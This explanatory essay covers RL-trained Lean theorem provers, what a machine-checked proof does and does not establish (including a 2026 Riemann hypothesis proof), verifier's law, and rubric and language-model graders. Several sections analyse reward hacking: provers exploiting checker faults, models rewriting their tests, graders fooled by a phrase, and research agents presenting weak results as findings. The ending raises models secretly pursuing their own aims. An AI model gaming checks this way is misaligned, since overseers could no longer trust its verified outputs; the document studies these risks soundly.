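Lean removes the problem of lucky guesses. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) uses it to compare the base and RL versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. In one condition, each model received the same prompt every time and only the random sampling varied. In the other, Burton required each proof to begin with one of 15 openings, which included common tactics such as `intro` and `norm_num`, and later added written hints. Goedel-Prover, trained with SFT but not RL, served as a control.

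| Prover and condition | Solved, 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, either condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL model, same prompt | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| RL model, varied openings | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Goedel-Prover, same prompt | 90 | 90 | not tested |
| Goedel-Prover, varied openings | 85 | 88 | not tested |

Burton concludes that RL created the ability to write proofs and also narrowed it. If the first claim were right, it would contradict the view that RL only selects existing abilities, since RL has no successful proofs to select when the base model produces none.

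But the base model probably scored zero because of the prompt. Burton gave it no example proofs, and it often wrote `sorry` or repeated the theorem. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* reports that with three example proofs in the prompt, the same base model solved 29.7 percent of these problems in 128 attempts and 42.2 percent in 6,400. Burton also did not test the effect of SFT, a large training stage between the base and RL models. In the developers' figures, SFT brought the score at 128 attempts to 50.4 percent, and RL added only 1.2 points. So most of the improvement that Burton credits to RL seems to come from SFT and the form of the prompt.

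There is better evidence that the RL model is narrow. On about half of the theorems, all 64 of its attempts began with the same tactic. With 16 attempts per theorem, giving it varied openings let it prove 20 theorems it had otherwise missed, but it failed on 3 it had otherwise proved. Nearly all of the net gain came from theorems that other provers usually solved. Averaged over three repetitions, the openings raised the RL model's total by 12.3 theorems and lowered Goedel-Prover's by 10.0. The RL model could evidently finish many proofs that it would not have started on its own. This suggests that a problem the model fails in a pass@k comparison may still be within its ability if the prompt leads it to the right beginning.

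It is less clear whether RL caused the narrowness. The SFT stage might have caused it, and Goedel-Prover also solved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with 16. Burton acknowledges that Goedel-Prover may have gained nothing from the openings because it already did well, and one control can't rule this out.

The developers' comparison of SFT and RL is more informative about the dispute. The RL model's lead grew from 1.2 points at 128 attempts to 2.8 points at 102,400, where it solved 60.2 percent of the theorems and the SFT model solved 57.4 percent. If RL only selected existing abilities, the SFT model should have caught up as attempts increased. The developers call this a genuine improvement in ability, in contrast with RL for mathematics in ordinary language. But the lead is only about seven theorems, and more attempts might reverse it. AlphaProof, which used far more RL, is stronger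 evidence that RL creates abilities, because its earlier versions could not match the final one even with vastly more search.

### Chess, Go and move 37

Published comparisons of language models usually start from a base model whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this by training chess models from scratch, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned through SFT to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, they solved chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

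RL steadily raised the share of puzzles that the models solved in one attempt. With 16 attempts, the 20-million-parameter model improved, but larger ones barely changed or sometimes got slightly worse, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. Models that predicted human games better before RL also tended to score higher afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster under RL.

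Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL merely sharpens existing preferences. They modelled sharpening as raising each move's probability to some power and rescaling, which never changes the order of the moves. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This rule fitted the trained models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the SFT model already favoured.

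Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but their threshold for "nearly absent" is generous. A move with a probability of 4 percent has a nearly even chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so Yue and colleagues could reasonably call its promotion selection. But if a puzzle needs three such moves, the whole solution would appear only about once in 16,000 attempts. The result therefore rules out simple sharpening, but not selection by reward, which can also change the order of moves.

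The chess models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and every puzzle had one designated solution. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as predictions for language models. They found a similar link between pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, but they tested only single attempts and did not measure how the probabilities of individual steps changed.

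Experiments with general language models also suggest that earlier training matters. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters stopped improving at chess puzzles under RL, and 1,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model did not help. The suspected cause is that the models knew too little chess. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) got strong play from a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on best moves before RL, but its written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. Training on sequences of moves instead gave comparable play, with reasoning that matched the moves.

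The most famous example of a machine discovering something new comes from Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised commentators. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, so the move shows that a program can go well beyond the habits of the players it learned from. The move doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations during play.

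Yue and colleagues give two reasons why RL on language models might not repeat this success. One is the vast number of possible outputs, which Polu and colleagues had also raised as a difficulty for proofs. The other is that a language model relies on pretraining to find any outputs that earn a reward. Pretraining makes learning possible but also discourages exploration, since most outputs very different from the model's usual ones are nonsense.

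The form of the search also matters. A Go program can consider an unlikely move, explore what follows and keep it if the position looks good. A language model that writes a whole proof before receiving any reward can't test individual steps this way, so a proof with five steps as unlikely as move 37 would appear about once in 10²⁰ attempts. AlphaProof's search is closer to the Go program's, because it can pursue an unlikely tactic without having to complete the proof by luck.

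## What a checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

Lean checks a proof the same way whether RL gave the model the ability to find it or only made the model more likely to produce it. Its kernel receives a statement and a proof term, with no record of who or what wrote them. *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The one-line proof that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12 would be equally valid whether it came from a base model that wrote it once in a thousand attempts, an RL-trained prover that wrote it every time, or a person.

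Training a model against Lean does not guarantee that its unchecked proofs are valid. The last stage of Goedel-Prover-V2's training used Lean's verdict as the reward, and the model solved 86 of the more than 600 problems in PutnamBench, so a single unchecked proof from it for a random PutnamBench problem is invalid more than 85 percent of the time.

### How training and checking combine

Suppose that a share b of a model's proofs are correct before anybody checks them. A checker wrongly rejects a share r of the correct proofs and wrongly accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is then

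b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)f]

NVIDIA's RL-trained verifier had r = 0.642 and f = 0.124 when its developers required full marks in all eight judgments, whereas a perfect proof checker has f = 0.

| Correct before the check | Correct after passing the learned verifier | Correct after passing a perfect proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 50% | 74% | 100% |
| 10% | 24% | 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 100% |

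Training changes b, which matters a great deal to someone who reads unchecked output and nearly as much to someone who relies on a learned verifier. With a perfect checker, b cancels out of the formula, but it still determines how long users wait for a proof. They need about 100 attempts on average when b is 1 percent and about 1.1 when b is 90 percent.

A proof that the checker accepts is equally well supported whether or not the model that produced it was ever trained with rewards. If a proof hasn't been checked, the only reason to trust it is the model's track record, even if the model was heavily rewarded in training. That record may be strong for common divisors and is poor for Putnam problems.

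The last column is idealised, though, because it assumes that the checker has no faults and that the formal statement is the one people care about.

### What acceptance does not cover

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

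The first question is the hardest to automate. Lean gives every function a value for every input, so 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and 1/0 is 0. An author who overlooks this when writing ordinary notation can prove a different theorem from the one intended. Someone who posted an earlier Lean "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis on the Lean community's forum conceded, after a reader objected, that they had not understood how Lean handles restrictions on where a function is defined.

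Programs that translate mathematics into Lean often get the statement wrong, as AlphaProof's did on 40 percent of a test sample and Goedel-Prover-V2's on 24 percent. The share of mistranslations among *proved* statements could be higher or lower. For example, a prover might be given 100 statements, 24 of them mistranslated, and prove 15 of the 76 faithful ones. If the typical mistake drops a condition and makes the claim trivial, the prover might also prove 12 of the mistranslated statements, which would then account for 44 percent of its accepted proofs. If the typical mistake makes the claim false, the prover might prove only two of them, or 12 percent of the total. The second case is probably more realistic, because mistranslations were common among the unsolved problems that people checked in an earlier dataset. But even 12 percent is far too many for anyone who relies on the proofs without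 reading the statements.

Experts can also disagree about a correctly translated statement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean. Members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. Yet according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question, which running the checkers again can't settle.

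Unfinished steps are easier to detect. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics contains this line:

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`

A Lean file can state the Riemann hypothesis correctly but have the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. An author can also declare the missing step as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's kernel would accept the lines `axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis` and `theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut`. The command `#print axioms` reveals both problems by listing every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on.

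An added axiom can be legitimate. On 29 November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a theorem about Dedekind zeta functions, which extend the Riemann zeta function to larger number systems. Its Lean proof declares three outside results as axioms, much as an ordinary paper cites theorems from the literature. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found exactly those three, but that somebody still had to confirm they match the published theorems. Until then, Lean has established only that the new theorem follows from the three axioms as stated.

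### Faults in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account from inside the Lean project, reports that for years people found very few bugs that would let a false proof through. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and in 2026 there was a short spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI agent told to prove something difficult would look for such a bug instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He had not seen an agent try it without being asked, only publicity stunts made to look that way.

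Training could produce the same result without the model planning it. Suppose a prover writes a valid proof of some hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts happens to write a faulty proof that the checker accepts. Ten of every eleven accepted proofs are then faulty. Expert iteration would fine-tune the model on the accepted proofs, and RL would raise their probability in about the same proportion. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against a clean copy of the tests, and so caught this kind of failure in the models that learned to rewrite their tests.

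A proof's origin can matter if the checker has a fault. The checker's acceptance is then weaker evidence that the proof is correct when it comes from a prover trained against that checker than when it comes from a person who didn't know about the fault. The remedy is to run a different checker, ideally one not used in training.

Lean's developers have long recommended exporting a proof to a plain data file and giving it to several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in versions written in other languages. This argument is stronger for proof checkers than for NVIDIA's judgments, which all gave full marks to the same false proof, because language models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. But the checkers all implement Lean's logic, so they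 would share any flaw in it.

Breitner therefore wanted a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. In July 2026, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, he began writing one that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. When it simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that both stand for the same set. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, but the bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it. His later checker, con-leche, instead has a general proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is sound.

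### The Riemann hypothesis

The *Riemann zeta function* is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average distribution, and many results in number theory depend on the conjecture.

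On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no proof for people to read. The note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said the page count was a joke and that the Lean "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

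The next day, in their joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof and answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

Alpöge proved the hypothesis as Mathlib itself defines it. The definition says that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean has to give zeta a value there, although the function is undefined at that point. A small change could make the statement false or trivial. Dropping the condition on negative even numbers would make it false, since zeta is zero at −2, and adding the assumption that the real part exceeds 1 would make it trivial, since zeta has no zeros there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of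 the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof.

A huge library might still prove a different statement under the same name. To rule this out, community members wrote a "challenge" file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement matches Alpöge's theorem.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of the remaining checks. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, the MIT mathematician had these results:

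| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | all accepted |
| nanoda, a checker written in Rust, on the full export | accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche on the full export | accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
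| lean4lean, module by module | all accepted, five of them after a higher step limit |
| Lean's own kernel on the full export | still running |

Ordinary mathematics also uses the three standard axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third says that when mathematicians group objects by a relation, related objects become equal in the result. An unfinished step would have appeared in the list as a fourth axiom.

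Two sources differ slightly on the last row. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted a day later that Sutherland's own run of that check had not finished. The difference matters little now, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels, including two versions of Lean's own, accepted the compact edition of this shorter proof.

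Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checkers ran on an inert export file, so hidden code in the Lean sources could not interfere with them, and dozens of people compiled the original library and got the same file. This weakens the objection that Claude was marking its own work. Sutherland also published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands. Anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a machine as large as his can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Few readers will, so most people who believe the theorem will be trusting other people's reports of the check, though those reports are unusually easy to test.

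The check establishes only the five theorems. They include the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function, but not for the broader families with similar conjectures. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require that a solution be published, that at least two more years pass and that mathematicians generally accept it, so the prize depends on their judgment as well as on the logic.

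### Hundreds of manuscripts, some of them formalised

OpenAI had taken a different approach a few weeks earlier, in October 2026, when it released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The news site The Next Web counted 722, while Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors.

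If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can check the formal statement and run the checkers, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Manuscripts without one are like the papers from a machine Kontorovich imagined, which writes 100 a day, one of them flawed. If each of 722 manuscripts independently had a 99 percent chance of being correct, we would expect about seven to be wrong, and the chance that all were correct would be less than one in a thousand.

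The formalised manuscripts give some evidence about the unformalised ones, since they come from the same model. That evidence is weaker if errors are also found by trying to formalise a manuscript. A manuscript may lack a Lean proof because Mathlib lacks the definitions its subject requires, or because somebody tried to formalise it and a step failed. A reader who doesn't know the reason has reason to trust that manuscript less than the formalised ones.

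### Who had the ideas, and who understands them

For the Riemann hypothesis, different parties supplied the ideas, the code and the understanding, and the understanding is the least complete.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to the summary of Alpöge's note in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them paraphrases a machine-written summary that may make no sense.

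This division of credit rests mainly on the word of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relays that the announcement came shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, though Alpöge denies that the timing was deliberate. His interests are a reason for caution about how much of the mathematics Claude contributed, but not about the theorem. The checkers' verdict doesn't depend on his honesty or on how Anthropic trained Claude.

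People do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two more familiar steps. The estimate concerns sums over prime powers such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within roughly 0.046√y of a constant. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make G(y) swing by amounts that grow like y^0.6.

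The hard part is to show that, for any small ε, certain positive combinations of such sums stay below y^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. With ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.59, and the second step shows that a zero with real part 0.6 would push the combinations above that bound. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no zero has a real part above 1/2. The last step uses a symmetry of zeta by which a zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6, so the only zeros with real part below 1/2 are the negative even numbers.

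The hard estimate, which takes most of the effort, uses chains of about √y *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, for readers who know classical number theory. The guide reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation dated 2 December and states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound.

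Root.cz also reports two complete expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI systems did much to prepare and which nobody has yet reviewed in full. The kernel checked only the Lean code, so the expositions could still contain wrong arguments even though the theorem is true.

In earlier projects, people generally understood a proof before they formalised it. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then led a project that finished checking the proof by machine in 2014. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers formalised the prime number theorem from a *blueprint*, a map of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on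 each other. Readers of Alpöge's proof are drawing up such maps from the code, after it was formalised.

### Correctness and legibility

Training for correctness doesn't reward clarity, and can reduce it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) found that when a model was optimised only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions became harder for people to check.

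To remedy this, they trained a small verifier alongside the models that wrote solutions. A "helpful" model earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model earned reward for incorrect ones that fooled it. As training progressed, people working under a time limit judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately. The method relies on the verifier being weak, because a hurried person is more likely to be able to follow a solution that a small model can follow.

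A proof kernel accepts a tangled proof as readily as a clear one, and Lean's kernel certified a 17-million-line library full of unnecessary material. But once a proof has passed, people can rewrite it for readers without risking its correctness, because the kernel can check every revision. Sernau and colleagues cut the library by more than 98 percent this way. They published a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long.

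## Outputs that no program can check

Lean could confirm that each shorter version of the Riemann proof was valid, but not that it was easier to read. So whether anybody can check an output depends on the claim being checked and on the means they have. In this section, a claim about an output is *verifiable* if somebody has the means to check it reliably.

Whether a program can check an answer also depends on the information it has. A program with the answer key can mark an AIME answer instantly, but *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that checking the answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. RLVR uses such keys in training, but people then ask the trained model questions for which nobody has a key.

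Suppose a language model proposes a new way to train language models. Some claims about its proposal are much easier to settle than others.

| Claim about the proposal | What would settle it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It is under 500 words long | A word count | None |
| It raises accuracy on a given benchmark | Training a model and testing it | Cost |
| Most developers will use it in five years | Waiting | Delay |
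| Researchers find it exciting | Asking them | Opinions differ |
| It is an important contribution | No agreed test | No agreed meaning |

The items below the word count need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "hard to verify". A large enough budget can settle the benchmark claim. A survey can settle whether researchers are excited, because their opinion is the fact in question. *LLM verification* (2025) makes a similar distinction between properties that depend on human judgment, which are cheap to check, and properties that depend on the world, which are expensive to check. People have to agree on what "important" means before money or a survey can settle whether the contribution is important.

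### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
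3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. By contrast, a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

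In *Verifiability*, Karpathy gives three conditions for a task to be verifiable: the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. Where these conditions fail, he expects developers to depend on imitation, or on skills carrying over from other tasks. He thinks this explains why models are so much better at mathematics and code than at strategy or creative work.

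As evidence for the law, Wei argues that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions. That leaves few popular benchmarks with hard-to-check answers for comparison, so we can't tell from the record how much verifiability contributed to AI's success on them.

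Easy checking isn't enough for training either, because how useful a check is depends partly on the model. Lean would check a short proof of an open conjecture in seconds, but a model that never finds one learns nothing from failing. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest models did so badly that it would have been almost impossible to build a useful check for their work. Anyone judging by those models could have concluded that the task was unverifiable.

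Developers can also work around some checks that are costly or slow. When a check is costly, they can predict its result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes improvements to model training and receives the predicted gain as its reward, with occasional real experiments to keep the predictions accurate. When a check is slow, developers can use questions whose answers are already known but emerged after the model's training data ends. Neither method helps when nobody can say what success would be. Developers will therefore probably automate tasks with costly checks well before tasks with undefined goals, though both kinds count as hard to verify under either version of the law.

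### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts can rate a research idea in minutes, but testing whether the idea works may take months. In a blind comparison from 2024, experts rated a model's ideas for research on language processing as more novel than ideas from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system that produced the model's ideas generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

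Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

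| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended lower on all four, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. The human ideas' lead in the final scores is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. The second method is fairer because the four or five reviews of one project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

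A likely reason for the fall is that the first reviewers had to guess how well an idea would work, while the later ones had experimental results. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain it, because reviewers gave both groups of projects similar scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, although researchers spent somewhat less time on the model's ideas (94 hours, compared with 113).

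Choosing from thousands of candidates may have made the guesses worse. Suppose that an idea's apparent quality is its real quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of a top-ranked idea's apparent lead over the average idea is then due to error, and that half disappears when somebody tries the idea. Human researchers also choose among their own ideas, but they have far fewer to choose from. The model's tournament could have had this effect if its ranking shared some of the reviewers' errors.

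These studies test how well experts can judge an idea that nobody has tried. Scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the model's ideas, excitement scores before execution had a moderately negative correlation with those after. Even careful expert approval was therefore a weak reason to rely on these ideas. The studies provide little evidence about pretraining alone, because the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model with further training, and added its own search and ranking.

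### Papers written by agents

Agents can now run the experiments and write the paper too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

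The agents did all the engineering without help, but showed poor research judgment. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, then presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents requested dozens of rounds of review from other AI systems, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. In this case, recognising poor research was evidently easier than improving it.

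This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures, but later models may do better.

They chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is unreliable. In NeurIPS's experiments, two committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, submitting 20 such papers gives an 88 percent chance that at least one is accepted.

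### Rubrics and language models as graders

Developers can still use RL when no program can judge the whole output. One method is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a language model can judge one by one. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where each c is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and the weights w add up to 1. A rubric for research proposals might give 0.5 for a testable prediction, 0.3 for a suitable comparison and 0.2 for explaining what is new. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) observes, RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

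A rubric replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones, but it can leave out the most important property. A proposal could meet all three of these criteria and still fail when somebody tries it. Many of the ideas in the study by Si and colleagues presumably would have done so.

The reported gains are useful but sometimes small. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Edke and Amer trained a model to rewrite search queries for financial documents. Combining expert criteria with measures of search quality produced gains of up to 6 percent on one measure of whether relevant documents appeared in the top three results. Rubrics can also supplement an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, which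 a comparison of final answers would miss.

A second method uses a strong language model as the grader. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) first train a language model to reason about other models' responses and compare them, using problems with verifiable answers. They then use its comparisons as the reward for the model they want to improve. They report better results than with an ordinary preference model or a rule-based checker, including on instructions that no program can check.

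The grader's training still depends on checkable problems. Developers are relying on it to grade uncheckable ones accurately too, so part of the uncertainty is now about the grader rather than the model.

### When the grader is wrong

Another experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows how much the grader's quality can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems whose answers are objects such as equations and matrices. Each problem had a reference answer, but the same equation can be written in many forms, so it is hard to write a program that recognises every correct answer.

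| Grader used in training | Average score on test benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 31.8 |

In a separate test on 168 difficult comparisons, the small grader agreed with people 83 percent of the time and the large one 95 percent. Even so, training against the small grader made the model worse. When the team used problems with mostly short numerical answers, the three graders gave similar results, from 28.7 to 30.5.

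Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slightly imperfect graders can do serious damage, whereas *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both could be right, depending on which errors a grader makes.

Suppose a grader rejects 30 percent of correct outputs and accepts 20 percent of incorrect ones, at random. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.2. Training still favours correct outputs, but the difference in reward is half what a perfect grader would give. If the grader instead accepts every incorrect output that contains a certain phrase, the model can earn full reward by always using that phrase.

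*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple version of the second case. A model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the grader checks only the last pair. A model that always got that pair right and guessed each of the others from four possibilities would earn full reward every time, but it would get all six pairs right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs can still be fooled during training, because training changes the outputs it has to grade. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based graders recognised more correct mathematical answers than rule-based ones in ordinary tests, but that in RL, models could find patterns that fooled the model-based graders. It is therefore safest to use an evaluation that played no part in the training, but this is hard to arrange when only the grader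 can judge the output.

### Delegating safety research

AI companies hope to use models for *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* sums up the main objection to this plan as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want models' help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe. If they also can't recognise good alignment research, a model trained on their judgments will learn to produce whatever they find convincing.

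Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, develop this objection at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their argument does not require models to sabotage the research on purpose:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing aims of its own.
2. They can't measure this directly, because that would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens.
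3. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it shows.
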